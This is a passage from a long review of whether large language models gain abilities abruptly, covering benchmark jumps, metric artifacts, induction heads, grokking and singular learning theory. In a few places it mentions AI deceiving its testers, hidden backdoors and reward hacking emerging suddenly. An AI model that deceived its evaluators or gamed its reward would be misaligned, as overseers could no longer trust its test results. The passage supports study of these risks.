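Such jumps are puzzling because a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, a contrast that Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) had described a few months earlier in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. As developers increase compute, data and parameters together, the loss follows a power law with only tiny deviations. Yet GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions, while the 13-billion-parameter model solved 8 per cent and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 per cent.

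Ganguli and colleagues explain that any one task is a tiny slice of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. They compare this to daily weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages. The comparison only partly fits, because daily weather goes up and down, while these scores stay flat and then climb. A staircase with many small steps may be a better comparison, because if a thousand skills each appeared suddenly at a different scale, their average would rise smoothly.

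Some of the jumps in the paper are smaller. One family of Google models went from solving 6 per cent of a set of programming problems to 13 per cent when the number of parameters doubled. The paper also describes surprises that involve no jump. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, ran on a version of GPT-3, and players found that with the right inputs they could get the model to discuss any topic. The model had this ability from the start, but it wasn't apparent from the game's design.

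Ganguli and colleagues see a problem in the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. Because loss falls smoothly as models grow, a larger model is a fairly safe investment, so companies keep building them. But companies can't tell from the loss which abilities a larger model will have, and these may include harmful ones that smaller models lack and that are hard to anticipate.

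Steinhardt had already developed a safety argument from this in a series of essays in January 2022. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, he uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and reserves "phase transition" for the sharp cases. He objects to forecasting AI by extending trends, as many researchers do, because trends in the field have often broken. He lists four breaks: cheap storage made learning from data practical around 1995, cheap computing made deep neural networks practical around 2015, few-shot prompting arrived in 2020, and in 2021 researchers reported networks that suddenly generalised late in training. He expects breaks to become more frequent.

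Four hand-picked events are weak evidence of a rate, and Steinhardt admits that selection and recency have probably biased the list. Two of the four are also changes in what was practical for researchers to do, not changes in one kind of model as it grows. But the safety conclusion does not need an accelerating rate. *More Is Different for AI*, his overview of the series, claims more modestly that some important failures will be absent from all existing systems and might appear too quickly for people to wait until they see them before acting. He recommends thought experiments to find such failures in advance, and also thinks that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones.

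### How a metric can produce a jump

The main challenge to this evidence came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argue that many of the reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A common metric is exact match, which gives one point if the whole answer is right and nothing otherwise. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all n tokens right is

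exact-match score = pⁿ

For an answer of 30 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 0.90 gives a score of about 4 per cent, 0.95 gives 21 per cent and 0.99 gives 74 per cent. The average number of wrong tokens falls from 3 to 1.5 to 0.3 over the same range.

To turn this into a curve against model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power law, and that p is e^(−loss). Suppose, for illustration, that the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size:

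| Relative model size | Per-token accuracy | Average wrong tokens out of 30 | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 10.3 | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 0.810 | 5.7 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.900 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.949 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.974 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 0.987 | 0.4 | 67% |

Someone who looked only at the last column would see almost no change over the first tenfold increase and a rapid climb after the second. A small test makes the jump look sharper. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true score of 0.2 per cent will score zero about two times in three. Large gaps in size between the models have a similar effect, because the curve looks like a step if no model was tested in the range where the score climbs.

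Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, performance on long answers jumped as the models grew. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, and performance improved smoothly. When they added more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

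Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the jumps that others had reported in BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92 per cent of these jumps appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests used these metrics, because if most did, most jumps would appear under them anyway. Another experiment is more convincing because it changed only the metric. LaMDA's jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared when the same tasks were scored with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by counting an image as reconstructed only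 if the error fell below a cutoff.

The formula for exact match also shows how such a curve differs from a phase transition. If the answer is 60 tokens long instead of 30, every score in the last column of the table moves down one row, so a model has to be ten times as large to get the same score. On a logarithmic scale of model size, the curve shifts to the right but does not get steeper. In a larger magnet, the transition is narrower and the transition temperature is closer to a fixed value. The exact-match curve has no fixed threshold, because any model that makes errors at all will score close to zero if the answer is long enough.

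### What the metric leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism in 2022. They noted that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement. When they measured the loss on six of their BIG-Bench tasks, they found that it fell even in small models that scored near chance. But they could not tell from the loss why the scores jumped or at what scale. They also pointed out that some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which do not require a long answer.

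The multiple-choice grade metric can only partly explain those jumps. On a single question, a tiny shift in probability may turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the score goes from 0 to 1 at once. But a benchmark averages over hundreds of questions, and if they flip at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. The average rises steeply only if many questions flip at around the same size, and the metric alone does not cause that.

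Part of the jump in the arithmetic results also remains unexplained. If a three-digit sum requires three correct digits and errors are independent, scores of 8 and 80 per cent correspond to accuracies per digit of about 43 and 93 per cent. Accuracy per digit therefore more than doubled between two neighbouring models in the GPT-3 family, though this is far less abrupt than a rise from almost nothing. The larger model is thirteen times the size of the smaller one, a gap too wide to show whether accuracy rose gradually between them.

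Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported Schaeffer as suggesting that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed". The paper itself claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and says that nothing in it should be taken to show that language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

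In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) plotted test performance against a model's training loss instead of its size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold and then jumped, even under continuous metrics. If this holds generally, developers who know the threshold for an ability could estimate roughly when it will appear, because they can predict a model's loss before training it. But so far, the usual way to find a threshold has been to train a model that crosses it.

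Chance also affects whether a model's score jumps, because training starts from random settings and two runs that differ only in those settings can produce different results. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks the results of such runs fall into two clusters, depending on whether the model has learned the skill. As models grow, the share of successful runs can rise smoothly. Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent, failed ones score 10 per cent, and the share of successes rises from 30 to 70 per cent. The average score then rises from 34 to 66 per cent, but a company that trains one model of each size will see either 10 or 90 per cent each time. Similarly, it is easier to predict what fraction of the supercooled droplets in the first section will freeze at a given temperature than when a particular droplet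 will. Companies can rarely afford to train their largest models more than once, so even if the average followed a smooth law, they could not use it to predict when an individual model's score would jump.

Perhaps the most important reply is that some dangerous tasks are themselves all-or-nothing. A program for breaking into a computer either works or fails, and getting 29 of 30 tokens right doesn't help the attacker. In such a case exact match is the right measure of harm, and the token-level score is useful only for predicting it. How steeply the harm rises also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. With a per-token accuracy of 0.90, a single 30-token attempt succeeds 4 per cent of the time, but an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts succeeds at least once almost nine times in ten. If a failure would alert the target, the attacker gets only one attempt and the chance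 of success stays at 4 per cent. A jump can therefore still be dangerous, even though Schaeffer and colleagues' result makes it less surprising.

### Forecasting the jump

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, lists the failure of simple extrapolation as one reason emergence matters. Researchers have since tried better methods. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on examples of the task. This makes the jump appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, and more examples shift it further. They fitted a curve, which they call an emergence law, to these shifts and used it to estimate where the jump would occur without the extra training. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

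The extra training works much like the weak field that reveals a magnet's approaching threshold. The result is the best evidence so far that small models contain usable information about a jump that their ordinary scores do not show. But a fourfold increase in compute is small. The 13-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 differ thirteenfold in compute, and the largest model in one family failed Word in Context while a model in another family succeeded with five times the compute. The method also requires training examples for the task, so someone must already have thought of the dangerous capability and be willing to teach it to a small model.

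Multiple-choice tests pose a further problem, which Schaeffer et al. (2024) analysed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model's score depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If the probability of the right option rises from 2 to 10 per cent, the model will pick it when every wrong option is at 5 per cent, but not when one of them has risen to 15. Forecasters must therefore predict how all these probabilities will change, and those of the wrong options fluctuate more than the general loss does.

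In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published results and found that simple scaling laws fitted test performance well in only a minority of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. A successful forecast on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the same method will predict a dangerous ability nobody has measured before.

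Some researchers instead look inside the model for changes that precede a change in behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this work, along with other ways to forecast what models will do, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Most work on internal precursors follows a single model through training, and success there would not automatically extend to comparing models of different sizes.

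### A stricter definition and a physicist's second thoughts

Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which a model performs a task well and has also formed a new, compressed internal representation that accounts for the performance. They therefore would not settle the question by improving the benchmarks. Addition illustrates the distinction, though the example is not theirs. One model could in principle memorise the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. Another could learn to add column by column and carry, a procedure that takes a few lines to describe and works for numbers of any length. Both would get the same score on three-digit sums, but only the second would meet the definition. The difference matters for safety because a model with the general procedure can do things that nobody tested.

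They list five signs of emergence, of which at least some should be present: new organisation as a system grows, a rapid transition that brings new organisation, compressed representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the use of what was learned on one task for another. So a jump can be part of the evidence if the model has also reorganised internally. They mention unpublished work on image-recognition networks by Guth and Ménard as a promising case. In that work, the statistical distribution of a network's weights (the numbers it adjusts in training) changed mathematical form at a particular peak in the network's error. They reject double descent, in which test error rises and then falls a second time, as evidence in its own right, because ordinary polynomial regression can produce it.

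Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that the analogy with physics carries over easily. In a magnet, complex behaviour comes from many identical parts that follow simple rules. In a language model, training adjusts every part separately to fit an enormous body of human text, so much of the model's structure comes from that text. A compact description of the result may still exist, but researchers have to find it and cannot assume it exists just because the model has many parameters.

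The physicist Ross McKenzie changed his mind about the comparison with phase transitions on his blog, Condensed Concepts. In *Emergent abilities in AI* (2023), he wrote that the comparison was more than a metaphor because Wei and colleagues had made it concrete and rigorous. Four months later, after reading Schaeffer and colleagues, he admitted in *Emergence? in large language models (revised edition)* (2024) that he had not done his homework. In *Reviewing emergent computational abilities in Large Language Models* (July 2025), he wrote that researchers had no agreed metric that showed clear discontinuities, and that true discontinuities exist only in the thermodynamic limit.

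The July 2026 version of McKenzie's review repeats the sentence about more than a metaphor and then sets out the objections, which are stronger. McKenzie points out that finding the order parameter of a new state of matter has often taken brilliant insight, sometimes worth a Nobel Prize, and that physicists must be careful how they plot data from finite systems before they can say a transition is present. A benchmark score designed for another purpose is unlikely to meet that standard by luck. He is also not surprised that emergent abilities are hard to predict, since physicists struggle to predict new states even in materials they understand much better than anyone understands a language model.

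### If nothing emerges

Sheng Lu and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation of the jumps in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* They argue that the supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, which is a model's use of the examples in its prompt, together with memory and knowledge of language. Training models to follow instructions, they argue, lets them use in-context learning more effectively. Krakauer and colleagues mention an argument of this kind, in which in-context learning improves predictably with size. The University of Bath, where one of the researchers worked, said when it announced the findings that language models posed no existential threat because they could not acquire new skills without explicit instruction.

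Like the alarming version, this version needs a separate argument about harm. Its conclusion would hold only if every route to catastrophe required an ability that appeared without instruction. A model that became steadily better at following instructions could help someone design a weapon, whether or not the skill came from in-context learning. Developers can also train a model directly for planning or hacking, and the resulting ability could be just as dangerous even though it would not be emergent in Lu and colleagues' sense.

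Researchers also differ on what counts as an emergent ability. McKenzie discusses a 2025 review by Leonardo Berti and colleagues that treats in-context learning as the emergent ability, whereas Lu and colleagues subtract it before they look for emergent abilities. The two groups could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the models have emergent abilities. Lu and colleagues' work does weaken the specific claim that the early benchmark jumps showed models developing independent reasoning. This is relevant to fears of a system that acquires plans nobody asked for, but evidence from the models they tested cannot rule out such a system in the future.

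### The five tests

Benchmark jumps come closer to having a known control parameter than the sharp left turn does. Developers know how much compute and data they used, and they can vary both. But model size, data and compute usually increase together, and comparisons between model families also include differences in design. Du and colleagues compare models by training loss, which puts different models on one curve, but loss is a result of training that developers can't set directly.

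Accuracy above chance could reasonably serve as an order parameter, since it is zero on one side of the threshold. Benchmark designers also chose most of the metrics before anyone saw a jump, but researchers later picked out the curves that bent. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families in BIG-Bench, which gives nearly 90,000 combinations, and some of those would look like jumps by chance. In a fair test, researchers would choose the task and the metric before training the models.

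Nobody has shown in these data that the change sharpens with system size, and the usual graph of scores against model size cannot show it. For a magnet, the control parameter is temperature, which is separate from the system size, the number of spins. The graph uses model size as the control parameter, so it has no separate measure of system size. Researchers could instead vary the amount of training data for models of several fixed sizes and see whether scores rise more steeply in the larger ones. They would need many runs at each size because of the variation that Zhao and colleagues found.

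Researchers identified most of the thresholds only after models had crossed them. Snell and colleagues' method is an exception and deserves credit for making predictions that could fail, though only over a fourfold range and for tasks that had already been chosen. If there were a real threshold in loss and researchers could calculate its position from small models, they could make predictions over a considerably wider range.

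The abilities in the original list include adding numbers, unscrambling words and recognising toxic comments. Wei and colleagues say that risks such as deception and hidden backdoors might emerge in later models, and Ganguli and colleagues describe most of their own examples of jumps as fairly innocuous. Anyone who argues that such jumps could lead to a catastrophe has to say which harmful task a larger model could complete, how many attempts someone would get, and what would stop them.

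## Abrupt learning within a single training run

Benchmark jumps appear in comparisons between separately trained models, but a single model can also change abruptly as it trains. These changes are easier to study because researchers can save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and look for what changed between them. The two best-understood cases are the formation of a circuit that lets language models continue patterns from their prompt, and the late generalisation of small networks that at first seem only to memorise.

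### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through components called attention heads. At each position in a text, a head gives weights to the earlier positions and copies information from those with high weights. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After the sequence A B C A B, it raises the probability that the next token is C, because C followed B the last time.

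The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The first head labels each position with the token just before it, so the position of C is labelled "B". When the model reaches the second B, the second head, called the induction head, attends to the position with that label and copies C. The rule works for any tokens, including combinations that never occurred in training. A one-layer model cannot implement it because no earlier head has supplied the labels.

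Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, had a visible bump. Most new abilities change the total loss far too little to show up on that curve. Olsson and colleagues called the event a phase change and suggested it was perhaps analogous to ice melting.

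They also looked at individual words in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. During the change, the model got much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Another change in the same window could have caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues tested the role of induction heads by altering the architecture. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing the current position with a "key" at each one. In their "smeared key" models, each key could include some of the previous token's key, which supplies the label that a first head would otherwise have to provide. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise do only to a limited extent, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small attention-only models,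 removing the induction heads also removed almost all of the in-context learning. The researchers did not run this removal test on their largest models, for which they describe the evidence as mainly correlational.

### A formula for the date

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when the heads form. If B is the number of text sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens, the heads start to form after about

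U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. For 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, that is about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the number of sequences reduces the updates needed by 23 per cent but raises the number of tokens by 55 per cent. The predicted and observed dates had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size had no significant effect. The number of tokens per update varied several thousandfold, and over such a wide range a high correlation can coexist with sizeable errors for an individual run. Still, a developer can calculate the approximate date of an abrupt change before training starts.

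Whether induction heads form depends on the training data. In one experiment, Aoyama and colleagues controlled how often a token reappeared in a sequence and how reliably the same token followed it again. When 10 per cent of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30 per cent of the time, but not at 20 per cent. In natural text, more repetition made the heads' rise steeper but did not change when it happened.

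Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that training in a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head. In this model, the time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the sequence length. Aoyama and colleagues, by contrast, found that induction heads appeared after fewer updates when sequences were longer. They discuss a similar conflict with another study and suggest that longer texts make the earlier match harder to find, but that longer natural-language texts also contain more repetitions and provide more tokens per update.

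*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three larger models, each using about a billion parameters at a time. Induction heads passed Xu's threshold at 23 billion tokens in one model and 20 billion in another, much later than in the earlier studies. But 20 billion was the first checkpoint available for the second model, so its heads may have formed sooner. Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Their share rose gradually in two models, but in the third it jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between consecutive checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Even this "sharp" rise may therefore have taken more than half of the training up to the later checkpoint.

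### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers could get every training example right, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly get those right too. They called this grokking. The standard task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the fixed number is 113, then 100 + 50 makes 37.

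In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The model soon memorised these sums, but its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The effect depended on regularisation, in this case weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions that work with small weights.

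The researchers then worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles, and a full turn takes care of the remainder. For each possible answer c, it computes

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets how far one unit turns the circle. This is largest when c is the right answer. A single slow rotation would give the neighbouring answers almost the same score, so the network combines five rotations, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns over 113 steps. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

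Once they understood the finished circuit, Nanda and colleagues measured how it had developed during training. They defined two progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change gradually before its behaviour changes. Restricted loss, computed with only the five frequencies kept, measures how well the general circuit works alone. Excluded loss, computed with only those frequencies removed, measures how well the network does without them. Both changed continuously before the accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the examples, then built the general circuit while still relying on memorisation. The jump came in a final cleanup stage, when weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

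A rough calculation shows how cleanup can produce a jump in accuracy. Suppose that on new sums, the memorised material adds random noise to the scores of all 113 answers, and the general circuit gives the right answer a lead of twice the typical noise. The network is then right about 31 per cent of the time. If the noise falls by half and the general circuit stays the same, accuracy rises to about 91 per cent.

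*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) explains why the general circuit replaces the memorising one. Both circuits can fit the training data, but weight decay favours the one that does so with smaller weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas the general circuit needs weights of about the same size for any number of examples. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the general circuit is more efficient.

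This account predicted two effects that nobody had reported. If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, it should go back to memorising, which the researchers call ungrokking. A new network trained on close to the critical number should generalise only partly, which they call semi-grokking. Their experiments confirmed both predictions, which makes the account more convincing than a theory that only fits known curves. Ungrokking often reduced accuracy on new examples to nearly zero.

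The experiments also suggest that a network's performance depends on its earlier training. A new network reached about 70 per cent accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, but networks that had already grokked still reached that accuracy after the dataset shrank to between 800 and 1,000. This resembles the magnet's hysteresis, though it may have a simpler cause. Varma and colleagues think that training sometimes finds a less efficient general circuit first.

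Results about grokking may not carry over to large language models, which train on much more varied data and usually see each text only a few times. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown the quantitative findings transfer.

### Small changes that add up to a jump, and small jumps that don't

A model can change suddenly without any of its parts changing suddenly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how induction heads form in a controlled setting. Many heads developed the behaviour gradually, and their contributions were largely additive.

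The sum can still produce a jump because a model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Suppose ten heads each add the same amount to the score of the right token, and 50,000 other tokens all have a score of zero. The probability of the right token is then e^s/(e^s + 50,000), where s is the total:

| Contribution of each head | Total score | Probability of the right token |
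|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 6% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 31% |
| 1.2 | 12 | 77% |
| 1.5 | 15 | 98% |

Each head's contribution only triples while the probability rises more than three-hundredfold, so no single head caused the jump.

In their 2023 quantisation model of neural scaling, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the opposite effect, in which many small steps can look like a smooth curve. They suppose that a model learns many separate skills, each perhaps all at once, and that some are useful much more often than others. If, for example, the model learns the most useful skills first, and the kth skill accounts for a share of the loss proportional to 1/k², then the loss remaining after n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n. This is a smooth power law, even if the model learns each skill in an instant. Learning the 101st skill removes about 1 per cent of the remaining loss and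 0.006 per cent of the original loss.

A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence against the sudden appearance of a dangerous skill, particularly if the skill rarely helps predict ordinary text. Researchers can look for sudden changes by tracking the loss on individual examples. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method that groups examples with similar loss histories and finds concepts that a model learned abruptly, even though the average loss shows no jump. But if a large model learns many thousands of skills abruptly, finding all the jumps will not by itself identify the few that matter.

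### Developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability, a research programme that Jesse Hoogland and colleagues set out in 2023, tries to understand a network by observing how its structure forms during training. Its safety argument assumes that important structure forms at transitions. If this includes dangerous structure, such as a mechanism for deceiving the people who test the model, researchers could detect the transitions and focus on those moments instead of searching a finished model with billions of parameters.

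The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same output. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, only the product matters. Setting a = 2 and b = 3 gives the same results as a = 1 and b = 6, so the best settings form a curve instead of a single point. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* explains that this redundancy can give a network fewer effective parameters than actual ones, and that the effective number can change as the network learns.

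The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the volume of weight settings around a particular minimum shrinks as the limit on their loss gets stricter. The volume with a loss within some tolerance of the minimum is proportional to that tolerance raised to the power λ. With two weights and a bowl-shaped minimum, a tolerance a hundred times stricter leaves a hundredth of the volume, so λ is 1. If the minimum is a straight trough, in which only one direction affects the loss, a tenth of the volume remains, so λ is ½. A lower λ means a simpler solution, in the sense that the weights need less precise adjustment.

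For an ideal learner that weighs all possible settings by how well they explain the data, the theory gives an approximate free energy for each kind of solution:

F = nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of examples and L is the loss per example. The preferred solution, like the equilibrium of a magnet, is the one with the lowest free energy. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50. The simple solution is preferred up to about 43,000 examples, and the complex one is preferred above that. Both free energies change smoothly, but the preferred solution switches abruptly, much as a magnet's equilibrium does when an outside field changes sign.

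Real networks learn by taking small steps downhill in loss, which is a different process. In the same essay, the author calls this gap their biggest source of doubt, but notes that researchers have observed predicted transitions in small toy models. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) instead connect transitions to saddle points, where the loss is flat at the point itself but falls in some directions and rises in others. They found that, in networks that classify handwritten digits, saddle points induce transitions between models that encode different classes of digit.

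According to Barez and colleagues, the coefficient's estimated value in transformers changes at times that coincide with known events in a model's development. Using a refined version for individual attention heads, researchers found a previously undocumented circuit for common token sequences whose parts may be separated by other tokens. Researchers have only demonstrated this version on toy models, however, and it takes a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

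The safety argument also depends on dangerous structure staying recognisable after it forms, and Xu's results complicate this. The initial set of heads in the induction circuit shared only about a third of its members with the final set, because some early heads decayed and others joined later. Inspecting the model at the transition might therefore identify the right ability but miss many of the heads that later carry it out.

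### A loose definition and a strong claim

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal representations "without assuming that they change simultaneously or discontinuously". This is sensible for grokking, because the circuit grows slowly while the accuracy jumps. But they also write that phase transitions matter for safety because "they undermine our ability to forecast what the model will develop".

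The second statement does not follow from the definition. A shift that takes half the training run would count as a phase transition, and developers who tested the model regularly would see it happen. In support, the survey argues that if an ability can appear after a small increase in size or training, tests of an earlier checkpoint are weak evidence about the finished model. This argument depends on the change being sudden, and it is correct when the change is fast compared with the interval between tests. In Olsson and colleagues' models, a developer who tested every 30 billion tokens would have found in-context learning fully formed at the first test.

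A change can be sudden and still predictable, as the formula for induction heads shows. It is still unsafe to extrapolate from a model's behaviour when that behaviour might change quickly. This narrower claim applies to any fast change, whether or not it is a phase transition.

### Whether the change sharpens

Bi, Zhang and colleagues made the most careful comparison of task sizes in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026). They kept the network the same and made the task larger, using addition modulo primes from 53 to 397. Their control parameter was the fraction of all sums in the training data. Their order parameter was how strongly the network's internal activity on new sums was concentrated in its five leading directions.

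The change became steeper as the prime grew. Curves for a version of the Binder parameter crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in a first set of experiments and 0.42 in a finer one. The peak in variation between runs also kept growing with the prime, whereas it would have leveled off in a smooth crossover. Bi and colleagues could not determine the order of the transition. Results for the two largest primes hinted at a first-order transition, but the runs did not split into two groups, as they should when two phases coexist.

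This is good evidence that grokking has more in common with a phase transition than a steep curve. But safety arguments usually concern larger models, and Bi and colleagues varied the size of the task rather than the model. They rejected model width and parameter count as measures of size because changing them produces a different kind of system. They also warn that a fixed network might run short of capacity with much larger primes. Because they measured networks late in training, their threshold concerns how much data a network needs, not how suddenly it improves during training.

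Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, used weight decay as the control parameter and varied model size from 0.82 million to 85 million parameters. The boundary between memorising and grokking was at a weight decay of about 0.016, and the estimates for the small and medium models were consistent. Verma leaves a full analysis of size effects to denser experiments. The threshold may be partly due to the time limit on training. Grokking took 1,090 passes through the data at a weight decay of 0.1 and only 83 at 2.0, so a network with very weak decay might grok if it were trained for longer.

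Two further studies from 2026 found effects of network size other than a sharper transition. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) compared bursts of activity in the training updates of networks of eight sizes. The exponent that relates the largest bursts to network size changed gradually during training, despite the term "phase transition" in the title. In the 356 runs that *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) analysed, wider networks needed more computation per step but grokked in fewer steps, which does not necessarily mean that the change was steeper.

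The original data on induction heads show no sign that the transition sharpens as models get larger. Models of very different sizes changed in the same window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, whereas a magnet's transition would narrow as the magnet grew. Olsson and colleagues did not design their experiments to test this, so they could have missed a smaller narrowing.

### The five tests

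Experimenters studying grokking can use the amount of data or the weight decay as a control parameter, varying it while keeping everything else the same. For induction heads, they can vary the amount of repetition in the text. Most claims about sudden learning instead use training steps, which are less suitable because they measure how long a process has run. The network is usually still changing at each step, whereas a magnet can settle at a fixed temperature before anyone measures it.

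Researchers chose many of the order parameters after studying the finished circuit. That is reasonable for explaining a change, but it makes the measure less useful as a test. Searching for a suitable statistic is riskier. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained one model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and found a transition in statistics of its vocabulary that did not show in the loss. They did not compare models of other sizes, so they could not tell a phase transition from a quick improvement in spelling.

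Grokking becomes sharper as the task gets larger, at least in one family of small networks, but nobody has shown that either change becomes sharper as the model grows.

Induction heads are the most predictable case so far, because Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses only settings that developers choose in advance. Varma and colleagues predicted the existence of a critical dataset size and what would happen above and below it. For some simpler learning problems, researchers can calculate the threshold exactly. Whether internal measurements can give a warning during training is a separate question.

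The evidence that abrupt learning is dangerous is much weaker. Adding numbers on a clock face and copying a repeated name are both harmless. Olsson and colleagues argue that harmful behaviour, such as reward hacking, could appear as abruptly as induction heads did. In reward hacking, a system gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its trainers measure success. They also argue that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to anticipate, which would be a concern even if the ability had developed slowly.

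## Learning problems whose thresholds can be calculated

The formula for induction heads came from fitting a curve to many training runs. A calculated critical point would be more useful because it could be derived from a description of the system, without first observing the change. Physicists have derived such points for a few magnets, and since the 1960s mathematicians and physicists have done the same for some simple learning problems. These cases are the best support for the idea that a genuine phase transition is predictable, but the calculations require a lot of information in advance.

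### An exact critical temperature

Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier located the critical point of the flat square magnet in 1941, before anyone had solved the model. They showed that the free energy at any temperature T determines the free energy at a partner temperature T*, where

sinh(2J/T) × sinh(2J/T*) = 1

The function sinh x, or (e^x − e^−x)/2, rises steadily from zero, so a high temperature has a low partner. A kink in the free energy at one temperature implies a kink at the other. If the magnet has only one critical point, that point must be its own partner, which means that sinh(2J/Tc) = 1 and

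Tc = 2J/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269J

For a temperature in kelvin, this is 2.269J/k, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

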